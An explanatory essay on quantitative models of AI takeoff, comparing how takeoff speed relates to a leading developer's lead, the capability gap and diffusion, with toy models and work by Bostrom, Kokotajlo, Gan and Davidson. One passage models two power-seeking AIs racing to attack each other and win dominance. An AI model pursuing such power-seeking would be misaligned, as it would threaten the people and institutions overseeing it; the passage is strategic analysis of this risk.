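# How quantitative models of AI takeoff link the speed of progress to the gap between competitors

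## What do takeoff speed, lead and diffusion mean, and how can a model link them?

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far greater ability. Many forecasters expect progress to accelerate during takeoff, because AI that can do AI research would help build its own successors. Since the 2010s, researchers have tried to model how many months or years takeoff would last, using inputs such as the supply of computer chips and the productivity of research.

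Several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI, so strategists also want to know how far ahead the front-runner will be and how soon others will catch up. If takeoff is fast, should we also expect a large lead?

The link between takeoff speed and lead affects how much a government might risk to be first. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, thinks it plausible that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, and that such a lead may be hard to establish. A well-resourced competitor might steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned. Both could be right,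 because Aschenbrenner's point is about how much a given lead would matter and the reply is about whether anyone will have one.

### Bostrom's comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument linking takeoff speed to a project's lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarised for an online reading group in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom asked whether one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. His argument compares the length of takeoff with the leader's head start, which ranged from a few months to a few years in his historical examples. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up begins, whereas if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. Even if two takeoffs overlap, a project that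 starts just behind might be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress is fastest near the end.

Bostrom listed other influences on the outcome, including the spread of ideas and the ease of staying ahead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, gave the spread of ideas much more weight. He argued that new technologies usually reach the whole world, or at least a whole wartime coalition, and that small groups rarely keep them to themselves. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Grace added in the comments that as long as outsiders supply most of the improvement in the leading system, the rest of the world is presumably improving at a similar rate.

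A later model removes takeoff length from the comparison altogether. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, imagine two power-seeking AIs. Each needs a time T to complete takeoff, and the later one starts after a lag L. The earlier AI then needs a time A to mount an attack, and the later one needs a time D to mount a defence. The attack comes first if

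T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to A < L + D.

Takeoff time cancels out of the model. With a lag of months, and attack and defence times of days, the model's illustrative probabilities give at least a 92 percent chance that a single AI prevails, however long takeoff lasts. This result assumes that both AIs take equally long over takeoff, and that the lag, attack time and defence time stay the same when takeoff time changes. Bostrom's reasoning gives reason to doubt the second assumption. In a faster takeoff, the same lag might leave the defender facing a much more capable attacker, and its defence could take longer to prepare.

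### Speed, lead and gap

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from one milestone to a later one, so a figure for it means little unless both milestones are named. Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, and counted minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades to centuries as slow. Christiano measured economic output, and defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. These measures can diverge if capabilities improve quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

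A recent example is *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of how long rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. Its takeoff starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering at an AI company, and ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On a capability index that runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the last, the leader needs about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1.

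The leader is the developer or country in front, and the follower is the one behind it. The lead, or calendar lag, is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment, measured as a ratio or a difference in logarithms, though Gan uses a plain difference on the index. The lead and the capability gap can behave very differently.

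Suppose two cars accelerate from rest along the same road, the second starting three seconds after the first, and each gains three metres per second of speed every second. The first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second starts, and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. The distance between them has grown more than fivefold, but the lead in time has not changed, because the second car still passes each lamp post three seconds after the first.

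The example of the cars comes from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* retracts part of his earlier argument that even a gradual takeoff could give one faction a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Kokotajlo had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a developer needs to hoard ten times as many ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

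The difference is large in Gan's model too. At the start of takeoff, a six-month lead corresponds to a gap of only 0.06 on the capability index. If the follower stayed six months behind, the gap under Gan's equations would be about 0.7 when the leader finished.

Researchers often measure capability by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that doubles its hardware and triples the efficiency of its algorithms has six times as much effective compute as before. If the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, the gap is one order of magnitude. This single figure makes developers easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether the leader's advantage comes from hardware or algorithms, and algorithms are usually easier to copy.

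### Diffusion and adoption

Diffusion here means the spread of the leader's capability to competitors through publication, imitation, hiring, copying of outputs or theft. Adoption means the spread of AI through the economy. Many authors use "diffusion" for either; Sarma and colleagues, for example, use it to mean adoption.

Their review separates the speed at which capabilities improve from the speed at which existing capabilities transform the economy. It distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. The delays between these can be long. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after initial adoption. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

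Takeoff could therefore be fast while adoption is slow, with rapid progress inside laboratories barely visible to outsiders. Modest improvements could also spread quickly and transform the economy without a dramatic jump in capability. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think takeoff and adoption will move together, while people who expect a rapid one argue that the two could move independently.

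Forecasts of countries' relative AI capabilities are outside the review's scope, so it doesn't estimate leads. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries best able to spread a technology through their economies, not necessarily the pioneers. If Ding is right, the country with the most capable AI might gain less power than a rival that is better at spreading AI through its economy.

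Diffusion between competitors enters a model more directly. Gan gives the follower two sources of progress:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

δ (delta) is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6 percent in Gan's main example. The follower's own research depends on its compute and on how much its current AI speeds up research. This research can be summarized by relative speed, which is the follower's own pace at a given capability as a fraction of the leader's pace at that capability. In Gan's example, comparing the two at the same date, with the leader at full speed, gives about 13 percent. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

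The equation also shows why a lead is a poor guide to what Gan calls catch-up time, the number of months the leader could halt and remain ahead. The follower in the example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because as it gets closer it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research.

### Three meanings of "correlated"

People who say that fast takeoff and large leads go together may have any of three claims in mind.

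One way to link takeoff speed and lead is to compare possible worlds. A forecaster who is unsure about both can ask whether worlds with short takeoffs also tend to have long leads. A joint probability distribution describes this relationship by assigning a probability to every combination of speed and lead. Modellers often estimate it with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly drawn parameters and looking at the spread of outcomes.

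A claim about change over time concerns only one world. In that world, progress may accelerate from month to month while the lead grows, shrinks or stays the same, as in the car example.

Policymakers usually need to know how speed and lead would change if a government slowed the leader or restricted the follower's chips. Sarma and colleagues urge forecasters to ask conditional questions of this sort, because policymakers can learn little from a probability alone about whether a given action would change it.

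A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Two developers reach a first milestone on the same day, and each need 24 more units of research to reach a second. Research speed is proportional to compute. The leader completes one unit a month and the follower 0.8. The next step is to vary the supply of chips.

| Chip supply | Leader arrives after | Follower arrives after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
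| Baseline | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Leader's compute doubles | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| Both developers' compute doubles | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |

Compute drives both takeoff speed and the leader's lead, so the two can be correlated without either causing the other. Fast takeoff goes with a long lead if the uncertainty is mainly about the leader's own chip supply, and with a short lead if it is mainly about the world's chip supply.

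Suppose next that both developers have doubled their compute, and the leader's government imposes safety tests that stretch its takeoff from 12 months back to 24. The follower would then finish nine months before the leader, because the tests slow only the leader. A chip shortage that returned both developers to their original compute would instead widen the lead from three months to six.

Gan's model of a pause agreement is a less artificial case. Both countries stop capability research, so the capability gap between them stays fixed, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Compute doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every year. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, a change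 that tracking the capability gap alone would miss.

### Testing whether a link is real

Speed and lead can move together in a model because of its equations or because of the inputs its author chose. The correlation is structural if the equations produce it across the whole plausible range of the parameters, and assumed if it exists only because of particular parameter values, starting conditions or events in a story.

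A modeller can test whether the link between takeoff speed and the gap between competitors comes from the model's mechanism or from its inputs by varying the parameters independently and checking whether the link remains. If the modeller samples fast takeoffs and slow followers together, the results will show a correlation that was already in the inputs.

Both kinds of result appear in Gan's paper. The 18-month takeoff, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are all targets from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan describes them as illustrative judgments. The equations don't derive the six-month lead from the 18-month takeoff, so the example isn't evidence that a takeoff of that speed comes with a lead of that size. The large role of diffusion is sensitive to the same choices. In a simplified version with constant research speeds and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies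 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight months.

The finding that catch-up takes longer than the lead is sturdier. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. For a follower that had been keeping pace, Gan proves that

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This ratio exceeds 1 for every positive u, and it is about 2 when u is 3.9. The sizes vary with the parameters, but the direction does not.

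An assumed correlation may still be real. For example, a country with many chips may also have many researchers and good security, and drawing those inputs independently would miss that pattern. Evidence for the correlation has to come from data about countries or companies, because the model can't provide it.

Varying the parameters also doesn't test the equations. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so catch-up slows as the gap shrinks. If the follower could steal the leader's complete model and run it, the gap might close in a single step, and catching up could take less time than the length of the lead. Checking for this requires a model with a different diffusion equation. Such checks have been rare. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that the researcher Tom Davidson's influential 2023 takeoff model had received no systematic independent replication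 or adversarial stress-testing, even though its results depend mostly on uncertain assumptions about how much research AI can automate.

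## Does faster progress widen the lead?

A toy model of two developers helps to separate what follows from the equations from what a modeller has to assume. The one below is an illustration, and its numbers are round guesses. Each developer has a fixed stock of chips and progresses only by improving its software. Let A be the level of that software, with A = 1 at the milestone where AI takes over AI research. At A = 2 the same chips do twice as much useful work. How fast software improves depends on how good it already is:

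growth rate of A = g₀ × A^b

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start, and b determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23 percent if b is 0.3 and lowers it by 19 percent if b is −0.3. If b is zero, the growth rate stays constant.

Two forces pull on b in opposite directions. Better software is like having more AI researchers, which speeds up research, but the easiest improvements go first and the rest are harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares these forces using a parameter r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Its equations imply that

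b = p × (1 − 1/r),

where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. So b is positive whenever r is above 1. Forethought's median guesses for r and p put b at only 0.05, so 0.3 represents strong acceleration.

### Two identical developers

Suppose two developers follow this equation with the same g₀ and b, and the second reaches A = 1 six months after the first. The second also reaches every later value of A six months after the first, so the lead stays at six months for any value of b.

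The capability gap behaves differently. Solving the equation gives

A(t) = (1 − b × g₀ × t)^(−1/b),

or ordinary exponential growth if b is zero. For g₀, take 1.4 a year, which means that software doubles about every six months. That is the pace that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates for recent software progress, before any boost from automated researchers. Dividing the leader's A by the follower's gives these ratios:

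| b | Ratio when the follower starts (year 0.5) | Ratio at year 2 | Lead throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 16 | 6 months |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| −0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6 months |

The ratio depends on how much the leader improved during the last six months, since the follower lacks only that progress. With b at 0.3, the leader's growth rate rises from 1.4 a year to almost 9 by year 2, so the leader makes far more progress in the six months before that point than in the first six. With b at Forethought's median of 0.05, the ratio rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 by year 2.

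Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to whole economies. It argues that if growth accelerates as economies get larger, a country that starts ahead could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output. Under the essay's growth equation, the smaller country follows the same growth path as the larger one, a fixed number of years behind. Its share of output collapses even though the lag in years stays the same.

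Accelerating progress within a single world widens the gap but not the lead. Comparing a fast world with a slow one requires a further assumption about when each developer gets the speed-up.

If growth is constant (b = 0) and AI makes research three times as fast, the effect on the lead depends on when each developer gets the speed-up. If each gets it when its own AI reaches some capability, the leader gets it six months earlier. Once both have it, they are still six months apart, but each makes three times as much progress in that time, so the ratio between them is about 8 instead of 2. If both get the speed-up on the same day, perhaps because a third company sells the tool to everyone, the ratio stays at 2, but the lead shrinks to two months because the follower makes up that factor of 2 three times as fast. The first case better fits AI that a developer keeps to itself, and the second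 better fits AI on general sale.

### A follower with less compute

Now give the follower half as many chips. Suppose that research has square-root returns to compute, so that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. Gan makes the same assumption. Half the compute then gives a relative speed of √½, or about 0.71. The follower needs 1.41 times as long as the leader to get from any level of software to any higher one, which means that

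final lead = initial lead + leader's takeoff time × (1 ÷ relative speed − 1).

The value of b doesn't appear, because the follower is slower by the same factor at every level. An initial lead of six months grows as follows:

| Leader's takeoff | Follower's takeoff | Final lead | Final lead as a share of the leader's takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 months | 11 months | 91% |
| 36 months | 51 months | 21 months | 58% |

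A faster takeoff therefore shortens the lead in months, because the slower developer has less time to fall behind. But the shorter lead is a larger share of the takeoff. If software improves a thousandfold over the takeoff at a constant growth rate, the leader finishes the 12-month takeoff with software about 87 times as good as the follower's. At the end of the 36-month takeoff, the ratio is about 17.

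The right measure depends on how the leader wants to use its lead. A government that wants time for safety testing, negotiations or new laws would look at the lead in months, because people do much of that work and may not get much faster. That lead is 11 months in the fast case and 21 in the slow one. A government worried about a rival's weapons would look at the capability gap, which is wider in the fast case.

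This pattern holds for any follower slower than the leader, as long as the initial lead and the follower's relative speed don't depend on how fast takeoff is. But they might. If fast takeoffs happen mainly when one company has bought most of the chips, followers would be slow in those takeoffs, and the lead in months could be longer too.

### Adding diffusion

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Suppose that diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, as in Gan's model, but measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two developers' software. Let growth be constant at m × g, where g is the normal growth rate and m is how many times faster AI has made research for both developers. Let κ (kappa) be the follower's relative speed. Then

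monthly change in gap = m × g × (1 − κ) − δ × gap.

The first term is how much further the follower would fall behind on its own each month, and the second is how much it recovers by learning from the leader. The gap stops changing when the two are equal:

gap = m × g × (1 − κ) ÷ δ.

The leader's software grows by m × g each month, so dividing the gap by m × g gives the lead in months:

lead = (1 − κ) ÷ δ.

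The lead, measured in months, does not depend on the speed of progress. Faster research makes the follower fall behind faster, but it also means that each month of lead represents more progress, and the two effects cancel. The gap in capability still grows in proportion to m. In Gan's model, the gap on the capability index similarly settles at the difference between the leader's pace and the follower's own pace, divided by δ.

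The factor m cancels from the lead only if δ, the rate of imitation, stays the same while research speeds up. If AI also speeds up imitation by m, then m cancels from the gap instead, and the lead shrinks to (1 − κ) ÷ (m × δ). AI could well help a follower reconstruct a method from a published result or understand stolen code.

The next table assumes κ = 0.71 and a normal δ of 5 percent a month. Gan's figure for δ is about twice as high, and neither figure is a measurement.

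| Research speed | Imitation speed | Lead | Ratio of leader's software to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5.9 months | 2.0 |
| 10 times | Normal | 5.9 months | 930 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 2.9 months | 30 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 0.6 months | 2.0 |

In the third row, faster progress shortens the lead in months but widens the gap in capabilities. Two forecasters could agree on everything in that row and still disagree about whether fast takeoff "increases the lead", because they measure the lead differently.

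These are long-run values, and a short takeoff may end before the developers reach them. With imitation at 5 percent a month, the gap takes about 14 months to move halfway to its long-run value. Suppose both developers become ten times as fast on the same day while imitation stays at its normal speed. The lead would first shrink to less than a month, the time the follower would now need to reach the leader's level on that day. A year later, the leader's software would be about 32 times as good as the follower's, and the lead would have recovered to about three months, half of its eventual size.

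Diffusion can also reverse the effect of takeoff speed on the lead. If the two developers are equally fast, diffusion shrinks a six-month lead to 3.3 months over a 12-month takeoff and to one month over a 36-month takeoff. The faster takeoff leaves the longer lead because the follower has less time to copy. This is the opposite of the result with a slower follower and no diffusion. The toy model therefore has no built-in correlation between takeoff speed and lead in months. The direction depends on whether a longer takeoff mainly lets the follower fall further behind or mainly gives it more time to copy.

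### Can a gradual takeoff still produce a dominant leader?

The best-known argument about speed and lead in a gradual takeoff, Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), predates all of these models. Kokotajlo started from the view, which he attributed to Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate, whereas many people who held this view concluded that no single project could, because rivals would always be close behind.

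Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is equivalent, and Kokotajlo thought that technology projects often have leads of about a year.

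Kokotajlo built a model to answer the common objection that a project could pull away only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project can publish its innovations for everyone to use or hoard them for itself. The project with the most hoarded innovations can therefore use more innovations than any other project, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If it also produces hoarded innovations slightly faster than its rivals, its advantage grows.

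Faster progress widens the lead this way only if the leader can hoard its technology for years. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, because they depend on people and institutions. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also argued that the leader would not have to sell its technology to survive, since investors or a parent company could fund it for about five years. By his account, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

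In Kokotajlo's sketch of such a takeoff, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's lead narrows from a year to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make them equivalent to 5 to 50 years. They would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo's own reply, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, has weakened the argument most. The review distinguishes a lead in ideas from a lead in time and adds a wind to the example of the two accelerating cars. Suppose the leader makes only 10 percent of its discoveries in-house and takes the other 90 percent from public research. Most of its acceleration then comes from public research, which acts like a wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between the cars grows a little, but the lead in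 time shrinks dramatically.

In the toy model, the leader starts with a six-month lead and a software ratio of 2, and research becomes ten times as fast for everyone on the same day. Public research supplies 90 percent of the leader's progress, and the follower gets all of that plus 71 percent of what the leader adds in-house. After a year, the ratio has risen to 3, while the lead has fallen to about one month. If the leader does 30 percent of its research in-house instead of 10, the ratio reaches 7 and the lead is 1.7 months. Kokotajlo, however, thought that a corporation with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

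A commenter on the review asked whether such an advantage depends on the lead in time or the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo conceded that measuring the lead in ideas might be better. The original argument is already close to this view, because it assumes that the lead in time a project needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. With constant growth, that is equivalent to needing a fixed capability gap. The argument therefore works if faster progress widens the gap between the leader and everyone else. Faster progress does this when each developer accelerates using its own hoarded AI, but barely does so when public research moves everyone forward together.

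The claim about leaks and spying holds up better after the correction. In the toy model, it means that δ stays fixed while research speeds up, as in the table's second row, where the lead stays the same length and the gap becomes enormous. Another commenter on the review made this point, and Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader but was unsure whether they would help enough. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* later argued that leaks will become much rarer once AIs have replaced human researchers, because no human will know the secrets and no human spy can join the team. Halving δ would double the lead in the table's second row to almost 12 months.

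Another reply is that followers could form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising an embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives trade more weight. If growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, a United States with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow the other 75 percent after leaving the bloc. In Kokotajlo's model, the size of the rest of the world is no obstacle because the leader can keep using what everyone else discovers, whereas in Forethought's example the leader loses that access when it leaves.

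Christiano also thinks size matters. The review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war, and could do so in less and less time as progress accelerates. Christiano's doubts were about smaller groups such as companies. A company has to choose between selling its technology and hoarding it, but a state can avoid that choice by taxing an economy that runs on public technology and spending the money on a secret project.

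### What the toy model leaves out

The most important omission is hardware growth. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a follower with half the leader's compute has as much as the leader had six months earlier. If it also starts takeoff six months later, it progresses exactly as the leader did, and the lead stays at six months whether takeoff lasts 12 months or 36. With fixed hardware, the same follower ended up 11 months behind in the 12-month takeoff and 21 months behind in the 36-month one.

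A six-month lead between two developers with equal compute shrinks, because the later one reaches each level of capability with more chips than the earlier one had. Under Gan's equations without diffusion, the lead would fall to 2.4 months by the end of an 18-month takeoff and to 0.9 months by the end of a 36-month one. Gan also reran the full model with a 36-month takeoff, but refitted it to the same six-month lag, so the rerun can't show whether slower takeoffs come with different leads.

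With b at 0.3, the toy model's equation reaches infinity after about 2.4 years, but real software can't improve forever. Forethought instead assumes that r falls as software approaches a ceiling, which it places 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If both developers face the same ceiling, an identical follower reaches it six months after the leader, and the capability gap closes. The gap would then be widest partway through takeoff, and the leader would have only a limited time to exploit it.

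Training new models takes time too. When progress speeds up, developers have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought estimates that each doubling of the pace therefore requires one extra doubling of software. For example, if the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it doubles after every six instead. That lowers b from 0.20 to 0.17, so the gap widens a little more slowly.

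A single number for software leaves out differences that affect copying. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from better data and from a few innovations that help more at larger scales of training. A follower with fewer chips would gain less from copying such an innovation than the leader does, but stolen or purchased data might help it at once. So δ could vary with the kind of progress and with the follower's compute, which the toy model treats as separate from δ.

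The toy model also gives both developers the same b, whereas in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) each laboratory has its own strength of feedback from AI to AI research. One scenario has three closed laboratories that exchange little. The leader's feedback is just strong enough to sustain itself, while the others' is too weak, and the laboratories' capabilities gradually diverge. This divergence follows from the assumption that the leader has stronger feedback to begin with. Such a difference could exist in reality if, for example, only the leader had enough compute to test what its AI researchers propose. The follower would then be on its own, slower curve, and the lead in months could grow throughout takeoff.

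## What do compute-centric models say about speed, and where would a competitor enter?

The toy model took the speed of progress as an input. Compute-centric models are designed to derive it from how much computing power developers need to train AI at each level of ability and how quickly they can get that much. The standard example is in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

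Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably use AI for a task after at most a year of preparation. At the 20 percent point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, though companies might not have deployed it yet.

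### Distance and speed

Davidson estimates takeoff time roughly by dividing a distance by an average speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between training AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do all of them, which Davidson calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and reaching the 20 percent milestone would take 10^32. The distance is therefore 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, though Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

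The evidence for this number is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two orders of magnitude. If the hardest tasks require training in which an AI works for months before it gets any feedback, the distance could be more than five.

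The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson first estimates these rates assuming that AI doesn't help with research. World spending on computing doubles about every three years, and the share that goes into the largest run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Past data suggest that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar in hardware and 1.25 doublings of efficiency in software. The software figure is an estimate of r, the returns to software research. Effective compute therefore grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 once the share reaches its cap. At those rates, it takes about eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude.

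Davidson then adds automation. If AI takes over half the tasks in chip research, human researchers can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much of it done. AI can do far more than that on its own half, but the human half limits overall progress. Under Davidson's best guess about these bottlenecks, automating a share x of the tasks immediately multiplies the speed of research by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20 percent of tasks speeds up research 1.25 to 2 times, and automating 75 percent speeds it up 4 to 64 times. Shortages of equipment and of compute for experiments reduce these gains.

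The model applies the same formula to the economy, which creates a second feedback loop in which better AI raises world output, so developers have more to spend on training. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks, after which spending on chips and research grows faster.

In the full simulation, the best-guess takeoff lasts about 12 years without automation and five with it. Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 parameter draws, in which the median takeoff was 2.9 years and the middle 80 percent of runs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years, excluding runs in which full automation came after 2100. Davidson redrew parameters that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development. This cut the median distance to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which is one reason the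 median takeoff is shorter than five years.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reduce the model to three cases. In the median case, AI has to cross 3.5 orders of magnitude at 1.3 a year, which takes about three years. In the aggressive case, it has to cross one order of magnitude at two a year, which takes six months. In the conservative case, it has to cross eight at 0.5 a year, which takes 16 years.

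### Why a shorter distance can delay AGI

A shorter distance between the 20 percent milestone and AGI makes takeoff faster, but it can also make AGI arrive later. If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a shorter distance means that reaching the milestone takes more compute. AI then starts to speed up research later, and developers have to make more of the progress toward AGI without its help.

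A rough estimate of the effect's size starts from the largest training run in Davidson's report, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI could automate 20 percent of tasks, then 2.5 times as fast, which is about the average speed-up from automation in Davidson's simulations.

| FLOP needed for AGI | Distance from 20% to 100% | Years until 20% | Takeoff | Years until AGI |
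|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 4 orders of magnitude | 15 | 3.2 years | 18.2 |
| 10^36 | 2 orders of magnitude | 19 | 1.6 years | 20.6 |
| 10^31 | 2 orders of magnitude | 9 | 1.6 years | 10.6 |

In the first two rows, the faster takeoff comes with later AGI. This structural link holds for any compute requirement, as long as AI past the first milestone speeds up research more than the AI before it.

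The third row has the opposite pattern, because AGI itself is easier to build. Davidson's Monte Carlo results are closer to this pattern. When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement for AGI from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Part of this second link is structural too. The distance can't exceed what remains between today's largest training run and AGI, so it can't be long if AGI is easy. In that case, the largest run will also still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, and its developer can speed up simply by taking a larger share. But Davidson also assumed part of the link by sampling the requirement and the distance with a positive correlation, and thinks the correlations among the inputs were probably too strong. Forecasters who expect AGI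 soon therefore can't infer a fast or slow takeoff from the date alone, without also knowing why they expect it soon.

### What later models changed

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, derives the growth of spending, which Davidson set by hand. Its main decision-maker is an imaginary "social planner" who runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

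The accompanying paper, also called *GATE* (2025), defines progress by the share of tasks that AI can automate. This share stays at 10 percent until effective compute reaches a threshold. With the default settings, each further tenfold increase automates about another 15 percent of tasks, until AI can do them all at 10^36.5 FLOP. Going from 20 to 100 percent takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, compared with four in Davidson's best guess. Developers can cover some of that by letting AI think for longer, which can replace at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute.

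AI feeds back into research less directly in GATE than in Davidson's model, which tracks the human and AI work that goes into research. GATE tracks only the money, and the planner can spend more on research as automation makes the world richer. By default, GATE starts from the same 1.25 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort that Davidson uses, then multiplies this by 0.35 because doubling a budget doesn't double the research it buys. The result is about 0.44 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of spending, which is too low for software progress to accelerate unless spending grows faster and faster.

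Epoch AI found that the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In its model, economic growth rises over roughly a decade to between 2 and 20 times its historical rate of about 3 percent a year. Each set of inputs produces one path, so these results aren't a probability distribution over takeoff speeds. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes them as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own view.

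One reason for caution about GATE's results is that they show how fast automation could go if the world agreed to pay for as much investment as the model's planner chooses. Epoch AI reports that the optimal AI investment for 2025 in the model is $25 trillion, 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 starts takeoff with a milestone inside an AI company, the Automated Coder, then follows the automation of research judgement and the approach to superintelligence. Its takeoff times aren't comparable with Davidson's, because AI could write all of a company's code before it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. The model also focuses mainly on AI improving AI software, while Davidson's gives hardware and investment large roles as well.

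### How reliable are the speeds?

The compute needed for AGI affects takeoff speed more than any other parameter in Davidson's analysis, and it is among the most uncertain. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a 25 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. If the median estimate of the compute required were 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the probability would rise to 40 percent.

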